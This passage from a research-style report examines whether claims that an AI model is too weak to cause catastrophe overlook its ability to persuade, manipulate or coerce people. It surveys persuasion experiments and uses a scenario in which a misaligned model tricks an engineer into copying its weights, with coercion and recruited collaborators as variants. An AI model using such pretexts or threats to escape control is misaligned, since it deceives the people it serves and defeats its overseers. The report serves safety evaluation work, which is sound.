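# Persuasion and Manipulation of People as a Gap in Claims That an AI Model Is Too Weak to Cause Catastrophe

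## What is an inability argument, and why might talking to people be a gap in it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Developers write them in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, usually before a major decision, such as whether to start operating a plant. The practice grew out of a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics doubted that following design rules made anyone examine how a system could fail. Under a safety case, the system is considered unsafe until its developer gives a convincing reason to think otherwise.

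Researchers, governments and AI companies have since taken up the idea for the most capable AI models. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, break a safety case into an objective, an argument that the developer has met it, evidence for the argument, and a scope within which it holds. In their sketch for a widely available chatbot, the objective is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The sketch is meant to meet this objective with an inability argument, which is the argument that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it attempts to.

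An inability argument has three main alternatives. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains all four as reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond.

- *Inability:* the robber is an infant.
- *Control:* the robber is in jail. The AI counterpart is a model that could do harm if left alone, but that monitoring and restrictions hold back.
- *Trustworthiness:* the robber does not steal. The model could do harm and reliably doesn't.
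- *Deference:* the head of the security service says the diamond is secure. For AI, the adviser would be another AI system whose judgement has earned trust.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments roughly in that order as models improve. Inability comes first because a developer who can show it doesn't need to know the model's goals or trust any safeguard. Writing in March 2024, Clymer and colleagues rated the argument strong in practice at the time but weak as models scale, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

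The claim also covers any setting the model could realistically end up in, including an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.

### From failed tests to a claim of inability

Nobody can safely test whether a model can build a biological weapon by asking it to build one, so the argument relies on substitute tasks. In Clymer and colleagues' version, a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) lists the strategies by which the model or its users could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real strategy. Testers train the model on demonstrations of these tasks and check that it still fails. This training is a form of elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. Without elicitation, a failure might only mean that the testers wrote a bad prompt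 or the model hid its ability.

For the argument to hold, the training must also bring out the ability, the model must not acquire it later during deployment, and the red team must be about as good at thinking up strategies as the users and the model are. Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors". They propose a margin of safety, meaning that the model should also fail easier versions of the tasks, so that a modest improvement after release does not make it capable of causing a catastrophe.

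In one example from Clymer and colleagues, a model steals the weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model) of a more powerful AI system. Its strategy is to get into the laboratory's servers through the network, and the proxy task is to spot flaws in how the servers check a user's identity. Clymer and colleagues do not present their list as complete, but the example shows how easily someone writing a test can narrow "obtain the weights" to "break in over the network".

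Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, apply the same reasoning to a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Scheming is their word for pursuing such goals covertly and strategically. They split the risk into three factors:

$$P(\text{harm from scheming}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will scheme})$$

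*Scheming inability* is the claim that P(can scheme) is low, meaning that the model cannot work out that its overseers are an obstacle to its goal, or cannot act on this by playing along, evading them or changing what they want. *Harm inability* is the claim that P(harm | will scheme) is low even without safeguards, so the model may scheme but is unlikely to cause harm if it does. Neither argument relies on the middle factor, propensity, which is how often a model tries to do something rather than whether it can.

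Balesni and colleagues describe the usual way to reach these claims in four steps. Evaluators draw a graph of the capabilities that lead to the harm and how those capabilities depend on one another, choose tasks that measure each capability, run the tasks, and combine the results into an overall probability. In practice, evaluators often leave the graph undrawn and the probabilities unstated, but the conclusion still depends on both, and in particular on the graph including every relevant capability. Balesni and colleagues say there is no agreed way to ensure that it does.

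### The step the model cannot do

An infant cannot steal a diamond. A small child who asks a guard to hand it down might get it.

Suppose a company wants to show that its model could not steal its own weights. It tests the model, with proper elicitation, on every hacking exercise it can find, and the model fails them all. The company then deploys the model as a coding assistant. One user is an engineer who already has access to the server where the weights are stored. The model tells her that last night's backup failed and that the folder needs to be copied to a new address before morning. It gives her the command, and she runs it.

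The test results were correct. The model could not break in and never did. It needed some understanding of the system to know what to ask for, but the engineer supplied the password, the permissions and the keystrokes. In the terms used by Balesni and colleagues, the company's graph had a path to the weights through hacking but none through a person with access. The model's failure on the hacking tests lowers the probability of harm through hacking, but it doesn't change the probability of harm through a person with access, which nobody has measured.

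The company might answer that a second employee must approve large transfers, or that an automated monitor reads the assistant's messages. Those may be excellent reasons to think the weights are safe, but they are control arguments, and they need evidence that the approvals and the monitor work against a model trying to get around them. An inability argument is supposed to hold without these safeguards. Any realistic setting includes people, and some of them have the skill or access that the model lacks.

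Balesni and colleagues recognize this route. Among the capabilities that tests aimed at misuse typically leave out, they list "targeted high-stakes persuasion", which means picking out particular people and persuading them to take extreme actions. Their examples are political leaders, company executives, staff with access to critical infrastructure and service personnel who handle weapons of mass destruction. These are well-placed people, whose job, skill or access lets them cause or permit unusually large harm. But the example tests that Balesni and colleagues sketch for causing harm cover sabotage of AI systems and sabotage of AI research, and none covers targeted persuasion. The closest is a task in which a model tries to get a reader to accept a misleading summary of a research paper, and the reader has five minutes to check it against the original. This is quite different from persuading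 a general or a power-grid operator to take extreme action. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, have since proposed an inability argument specifically for manipulation.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

*Persuasion* here means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. It includes honest argument, though some writers use the word for honest argument alone. The broader usage follows *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which calls the honest kind *rational persuasion*. Rational persuasion works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

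*Manipulation* is persuasion that works by deceiving people or by exploiting emotional or cognitive weaknesses. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition adds that it tends to degrade the person's ability to decide for themselves. *Deception*, one form of manipulation, is deliberately planting a false belief, such as the invented backup failure. The model could instead have manipulated the engineer without saying anything false, by playing on her dread of letting her team down the night before a launch.

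*Coercion* uses threats to change the consequences of a person's choices. A message offering to keep quiet about the engineer's private emails if she copies the folder would be coercion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats coercion as separate from manipulation because it forcibly narrows a person's choices. Dassanayake and colleagues classify it as manipulation, and Balesni and colleagues explicitly include it in their definition of targeted high-stakes persuasion. The classification hardly matters for an inability argument, because a written threat is one more way to get a person to act, and a set of tests that omits threats is incomplete.

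The tests should also cover honest argument. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that rational persuasion can cause harm when the listener lacks a fact. For example, someone might follow good advice to feed a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to something in it. They also acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite sound evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session.

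The distinctions do affect how well a model's result on one test predicts its result on another. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which studies AI agents influencing other AI agents, treats deception and persuasion as requiring different skills. A deceiver has to identify what the target cannot check and keep a false story consistent. If that carries over to human targets, as seems likely, a model's poor performance in a debate about tax policy would be weak evidence that it could not sustain a lie about a backup.

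A human collaborator is anyone who does something that advances the model's goal, whether or not they know they are doing so. The engineer who believes she is fixing a backup is an unwitting collaborator. She would be a witting one if she knew the model was trying to escape and helped anyway, for money, out of fear, or because it had convinced her that it deserved to be free. The model needs only a plausible pretext to recruit an unwitting collaborator, though anyone who checks the pretext may expose it. To recruit a witting one, the model has to reveal its aim and risk being reported, but someone who knowingly helps can improvise, hide evidence and contribute skills that the model did not request.

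### Whose goal is it?

This report is about models acting on their own goals. People using a model to defraud pensioners or flood an election with propaganda are a different problem, with different remedies. Much of the evidence still comes from cases where a human chose the goal, partly because realistic tests of manipulation raise ethical problems (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

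The study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind is typical of the more careful studies in this area. Across nine experiments with 10,101 participants in total, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal to pursue in conversations about public policy, finance or health. In one condition they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another they gave it only the goal and let it choose its methods, apart from an instruction not to deceive.

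Tests that instruct a model to persuade people are still useful for an inability argument. The argument says the model could not cause the harm *even if it tried*, and the instruction is a reasonable way of making it try. Balesni and colleagues take the same view of capability tests designed with misuse in mind, and want them in safety cases about scheming too. There is less evidence about the work that surrounds the conversation. In a fraud or an influence campaign, a person picks the victims, sets up the accounts and handles the money. A model working alone would have to do those things itself or find someone to do them, while hiding its purpose from its developers. Success in misuse therefore shows that a model's messages can persuade people, but much less about whether it could run the whole operation.

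### Where the worry came from

The idea is older than language models. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was arguing with people who proposed to keep an advanced AI in sealed hardware, with one text channel to its programmers. He replied that a smarter-than-human AI would convince them to let it out. One of them, Nathan Russell, could not imagine being convinced, so Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private chat for at least two hours and to pay $10 if he failed. He won that game in March 2002, and in July he won another against David McFadzean with $20 at stake. Under the rules he followed, he could not offer real money or make real threats, and the other player could refuse to let him out for any reason or none. Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two.

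Both sides agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can say why the gatekeepers gave in. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is fair for five games in which a human played the part of the AI. But the games do undermine the confidence of people who feel certain that they could always say no. The rules he wrote up afterwards also exclude what may be the easier case. He observed that if security were lax, a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone.

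The AI in those games was supposed to be far beyond human ability, so nobody would write an inability argument for it. People began to worry about weaker models when they asked which abilities would arrive first. In a 2021 essay on risks from AI persuasion, Beth Barnes suggested that strong persuasion could come some years before long-range planning, because conversations last only minutes or hours, listeners' reactions give quick feedback for training, and skilled human persuaders provide plenty to imitate. Barnes was thinking more of the spread of ideologies and people's attachment to AI companions than of an AI talking an employee into revealing a password. Barnes put the threat at perhaps a tenth of that from the more standard ways AI could escape human control, and argued that evolution should have left people hard to sway in short exchanges with parties they have no reason to trust.

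Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, forecast in October 2023 that AI would outdo humans at persuasion "well before" it outdid them at general intelligence. If he was right, the sequence that Clymer and colleagues laid out has a problem at its start. Developers would be relying on inability while a model's hacking and laboratory scores still looked reassuring, even though its ability to influence people was already more advanced than its skills in those areas. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a similar fear, that an AI could convince humans to act for it before it can act in the world on its own, but argues that the persuasive power models show in experiments has yet to appear in real politics.

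## How persuasive are language models in a single conversation?

The experiments that Tadepalli contrasts with real politics mostly follow one design. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, such as that the minimum wage should rise, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a conversation with a persuader or a control conversation about something unrelated, and afterwards they rate the statement again. The usual measure of persuasion is the percentage-point shift, which is how much further the persuader's group moved than the control group. If people who started at 40 average 54 after talking to the persuader and 41 after the control conversation, the shift is 13 points.

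The control group is needed because people change their ratings even when nobody argues with them. They reconsider, click carelessly or soften an extreme answer, and random assignment spreads these changes evenly across both groups. If the control group also chats with an AI, the comparison cancels out any effect of spending ten minutes with a chatbot as well.

### Against champion debaters

The most demanding comparison of language models with human persuaders so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The team preregistered the experiments, meaning that it filed its plans before collecting any data.

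The first three experiments measured opinions on ten positions in UK policy. Each participant had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with either a human or an AI, and wasn't told which. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. All the conversations took place between October 2025 and May 2026.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their shift against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
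|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, three hours' live practice, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues, same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about eight paid hours of research, same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The laypeople came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 Prolific workers who had spent three weeks competing to change strangers' minds. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the positions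 that everyone would argue.

The AI's lead over the debaters is 4.6 points using its pooled results from all three experiments, and 6.0 points using only its results from the debaters' own experiment.

An average could hide a few unusually persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each human persuader. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average. The highest, for a debater, was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's average. Among participants who began opposed, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up in support, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various human groups. Some people will cross the midpoint between two ratings without any persuasion, so the difference between the groups is more informative than the 48% alone.

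Forty-three of the debaters tried again after two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used more facts. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could easily be chance, and the gap to the AI narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

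The gap closed when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI take about as long as a debater to reply and write about as little. Without those limits, it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

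The set-up favoured the AI in some ways. The humans could not paste in prepared text or start typing until the other person had replied. They were also arguing with strangers, in writing, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or people the listener already trusts might do better. These are good reasons not to conclude that AI is generally the better persuader, but they matter much less for an inability argument, because a deployed model usually works in text and can write quickly.

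### Voters, advertisements and conspiracy theories

Other teams have found sizeable effects with different topics and comparisons. The best-known early result comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which used GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model argued against it over three rounds with evidence tailored to each person. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later, even though researchers had long regarded such beliefs as very hard to shift.

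The finding looks sound, although the journal *Science* attached a warning to the paper in 2026, after the three researchers reported that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September, covering 2,044 believers, and the drop in belief is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

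In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models argue for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They also tested persuasion about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. In all three countries, three to five rounds of conversation changed people's preferences and how they said they would vote. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements, but the advertising figures came from earlier experiments with other participants, so the comparison is loose.

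Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, directly compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. In August 2025 they randomly assigned Americans to chat with one of four models, watch a 30- to 60-second advertisement, or view something unrelated to politics. On whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, the advertisement raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots argued against an increase and shifted opinion by 13.6 points in that direction. A technical fault left the screen blank during the minimum-wage advertisement, so the researchers took the comparison figure from an earlier study of theirs. It was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after adjusting for differences between the two sets of participants.

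In a second experiment that November, newer models argued against whatever each participant already thought. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 18.7% of people to change sides, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%, after subtracting the share who switched in the control group. There was no advertisement in this round. These percentages can't be compared directly with the Hackenburg results, which measure movement along a 0–100 scale.

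The chat also took far more of the participant's time than the advertisement did, because a typical conversation in the August experiment ran to seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. But a campaign can show an advertisement to people who would never start a conversation with a chatbot.

### Why a review of the evidence found a draw

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found that AI and human persuaders were about equally persuasive. They pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared the two directly. The difference, measured as Hedges' *g* (the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation), was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

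The paper came out in December 2025, but its search for studies ended that May, so the models it covers run from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of its twelve estimates come from tests in which participants read a single message and could not reply. Results also varied between studies much more than chance would produce, so the near-zero average includes some clear wins and some clear losses for the AI.

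The meta-analysis supports live conversation as an explanation for the difference, but not newer models. When Hölbling and colleagues considered model, topic and format together, live conversation gave AI an advantage of about half a standard deviation over one-shot messages. Newer models did no better than older ones, and GPT-3 models came out ahead of GPT-4 models. Hölbling and colleagues warn that twelve estimates are too few to separate so many factors. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

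Chen and colleagues provide the better evidence that models have improved. Their earlier study, one of the seven in the meta-analysis, found no significant difference between chatbot and human persuasion. When they ran a very similar experiment with newer models, the chatbots were more persuasive. The human opponents in the Hackenburg experiments were also far stronger than those in most of the older studies, which should have made it harder for the AI to win. The meta-analysis's finding of a draw was probably a fair summary of the models and formats that researchers had tested by early 2025, but it is out of date for current models in conversation.

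### Winning by volume

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive because it gives more information. They instructed it to persuade by supplying facts, the strategy that worked best in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). An automated fact-checker counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the slowed-down AI.

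Across 13 groups of persuaders, some human and some AI, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Participants' ratings of their partners also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered its ratings for strength of argument and for how much people felt they had learned by nearly 12 points each, but lowered its ratings for being enjoyable or understanding by only about half as much.

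The number of claims cannot fully explain the results, though. Coaching raised the debaters' output by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, to a total of fewer than five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive, so each of the humans' claims may have been slightly more effective. The restricted AI also wrote less, replied later and seemed more human than the unrestricted one, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the number of claims.

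Other evidence on whether facts make models more persuasive is mixed. Lin and colleagues found that models became less persuasive when forbidden to use facts and evidence. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may simply make a model argue badly. They tested the Hackenburg team's instructions to use many facts and found that, overall, these worked no better than just telling the model to persuade. The instructions helped Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0. In their transcripts, larger shifts in opinion were associated with concrete suggestions for action, but had no clear connection with cited sources and numbers. The suggestions may not have caused the shifts, because a model may start suggesting actions after the person has begun to agree. Still, a developer who tests persuasion with only one set of instructions could substantially underestimate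 how persuasive the model can be.

A model's claims need not be true to persuade people. In the Hackenburg experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

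In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models were allowed to lie. They could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy came away trusting AI more than those who heard the case against it. Instructing the models to use only accurate information greatly weakened the case for the conspiracy, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to make that case.

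Refusals and instructions to be accurate do little to support the argument that a model is too weak to cause catastrophe, because a refusal is evidence about what the model tends to do and an instruction to be accurate is a safeguard.

### Getting people to act

A change in someone's rating from 50 to 63 is only loosely related to whether they would do something for a model, such as copy a folder. The fourth Hackenburg experiment therefore measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

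Compared with a control chat, the professional canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, which is the basis for the claim that the AI was more than three times as effective. The 14.7 pence difference is well supported, but the ratio is less certain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts by those who gave.

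The stakes were tiny, the researchers had given participants the money a few minutes earlier, and few people object to the cause. When the researchers offered the same participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and agreed to hear from the organisation. Conversations of about seven minutes with a language model raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

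Success at changing opinions did not predict success at getting signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two was 0.05. In the second experiment, the fact-heavy strategy was the best of eight for changing opinions and the worst for signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model mix all the techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. The strategies differed so little on signatures that a correlation would have been hard to detect, so the true figure may not be zero. Still, these results don't justify assuming that models that are better at changing opinions are also better at getting people to act.

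The signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause but had not acted on it, while the opinion changes came mostly from people who did not support it. This is worrying in the backup example, because the engineer already believes in backups, and the model only has to get her to act on that belief by typing a command on the right machine.

### People who agreed to talk

Participants in these experiments were volunteers, most of them paid, who gave the persuader several minutes of nearly undivided attention. In the voter study, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's (2025) summary. In ordinary use, people might not give a model that much attention for a political argument, but workers already give it to an AI assistant on job-related matters.

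The requests were also easy to grant, since nobody had to break a rule, risk their job, hide something from a colleague or act against an employer. The experiments on conspiracy theories tested lies, and Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulative techniques, but the main results here come from open argument about public questions or charity. A shift of 13 points on immigration policy can't be converted into the chance that a systems administrator hands over a password. Getting the password might be much harder, since the administrator has had training and can call somebody to check. It might also be easier, since people routinely follow plausible requests at work without being persuaded of anything.

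Each conversation was a single sitting with a stranger assigned by computer. The model could not choose a promising target, come back the next day with a better argument, or learn from its failures with other people. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work whether repeated conversations would have a cumulative effect.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, the researchers asked participants to rate the same positions again to see whether the effect of one conversation lasts. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. This fading is a serious limitation for anyone trying to swing an election, but it would not have protected the weights in the backup example, where the engineer only had to believe the model long enough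 to run a command.

A large effect in an experiment might amount to little in public life, possibly because the effect fades or because it is hard to get people to listen at all. A field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, also suggests that the effect in public life may be small.

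## Does persuasion measured in experiments carry over to ordinary life?

In the autumn of 2026, three writers compared the experiments with real-world events and concluded that the results mostly don't carry over. Tadepalli, the bluntest of the three, argues that any political campaign or intelligence agency can now use models that out-argue champion debaters, so if the results carried over, somebody should be able to point to the effects. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, expects a series of bottlenecks to hold AI persuasion back for years, whether people use it for good or ill. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments.

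Tadepalli's evidence covers politics and social media, but not other kinds of influence, such as an AI running a platform and manipulating what people see there.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the November 2026 US congressional elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost heavily. Tadepalli gives more weight to the polls than to the result, because Republicans should have beaten their polls if AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign. In key races, the polls instead underestimated Democrats by about four points.

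This is weak evidence about persuasive ability. A president's party usually loses ground at the midterms, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Polls can also miss by four points for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a wrong guess about who will vote. And viewers can't argue with an AI-generated advertisement or ask it questions, so it lacks the live conversation that most of the strongest experimental results depend on.

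Chatbot canvassing is a closer match. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (Watson, 2026) describes campaigns that load a chatbot with approved material and have it text voters, record what they care about and sometimes try to change their minds. In one campaign that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of targeted voters responded, and 10–20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more.

In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a company that sells the service, gives higher figures, with a reply rate of 5–10% and 10–20% of those who reply exchanging ten or more texts. Santalucia also reports 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred texts. These figures can be consistent if many replies go no further or if each voter received several texts, and in either case nearly everyone ignored the messages.

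But a Republican strategist told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only when somebody answers. The reply rate therefore mostly measures how people feel about campaign texts (one voter in Cleveland was getting up to five a day). It doesn't show how persuasive the chatbot was once a conversation began, and none of these figures show whether anyone changed their vote.

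Some arithmetic helps here. The share of voters that a campaign persuades is roughly

$$P(\text{persuaded}) = P(\text{replies}) \times P(\text{keeps talking} \mid \text{replies}) \times P(\text{persuaded} \mid \text{keeps talking})$$

Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people, 1.7% of them (1,700) reply, and 10–20% of those who reply have a long conversation with the chatbot. That makes 170 to 340 long conversations. Even if these were extremely effective and won over 21% of people, the campaign would gain only 36 to 71 supporters, less than 0.1% of the people it texted and too few for any poll to detect. So the midterms look much as they would if the experiments were entirely right about people who talk to a chatbot, and we can't use them to judge whether the experiments are right.

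### Influence operations without an audience

Governments and their proxies have also used language models for propaganda. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations run from Russia, China and Iran with the help of ChatGPT. The first report covered five operations and rated them on the Breakout Scale, which has six levels and measures how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. None scored above 2. According to Tadepalli, many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

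That report is more than two years old, and the models have improved a lot since. Also, OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, though one that swayed many people would be hard to miss. More recent reports describe extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment, and influence operations using it to produce material quickly in many languages. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists these cases in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) and cautions that they don't show how effective the influence is.

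Tadepalli also gives an example from social media, where the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that an unknown account with a slick one-liner ever changed anyone's mind. That seems right, but it is a hunch, and Tadepalli presents it as anecdote.

### Getting people to listen

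Simon and Tadepalli give the same main explanation for the gap. Researchers pay participants to read what the persuader writes, but people outside a study haven't agreed to read it. Simon calls being persuasive the "easy" part, and says that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI.

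Cost estimates are consistent with this explanation. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a chatbot campaign would spend between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Running the model costs almost nothing. Most of the money goes to getting people to talk to it, so even a very persuasive model reduces the total by only about a quarter to a half.

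Tadepalli also suggests that people who agree to take part in a study probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This is less convincing, because participants in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy-theory experiment named a theory they actually believed, and the model still weakened their belief in it.

### An assistant with a hidden brief

If lack of attention is what limits persuasion, persuasion should work better on people who already talk to a chatbot every day. Yamil Velez of Columbia University and two colleagues tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an AI assistant with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups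 for eight more weeks.

One group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only where the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the normal assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. The researchers chose the topic because few Americans have firm views on it and it touches on everyday matters like jobs and money. They paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

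Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot proposal. The open conversation changed the vote by 21 percentage points, and the covert persuasion changed it by one point, which could easily be chance.

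Part of the reason is that the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Forty percent of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to create more openings. Most other political subjects would come up even less often. The paper cites Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

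Lack of exposure doesn't explain everything, though. Adjusting for people who never saw the arguments only doubles the estimate, to 0.068 standard deviations. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The arguments were also short and placed within answers about something else. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

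A side experiment supports this reading. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For some participants, the assistant had a similar hidden instruction to present social media favourably. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion was several times more effective when the conversation was about the slanted topic.

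This is the best evidence so far for the sceptical view, and it deserves weight in an inability argument. The participants used the assistant regularly and mostly trusted it, yet it barely changed their views. But the assistant could mention basic income only in passing, at most once per session, and only when the conversation had already touched on a subject like personal finances or AI's effect on the economy. A model trying to get an engineer to copy a folder could raise the subject more easily, because the engineer is already there to discuss servers and backups. The social media test is closer to that situation than the main result is.

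The researchers kept the instruction mild on purpose and didn't train the models to persuade. They note that a determined company might achieve more, at a greater risk of discovery. Even with the mild instruction, users in the covert group were slightly more likely to feel that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages during the eight weeks.

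### Reddit users who wanted an argument

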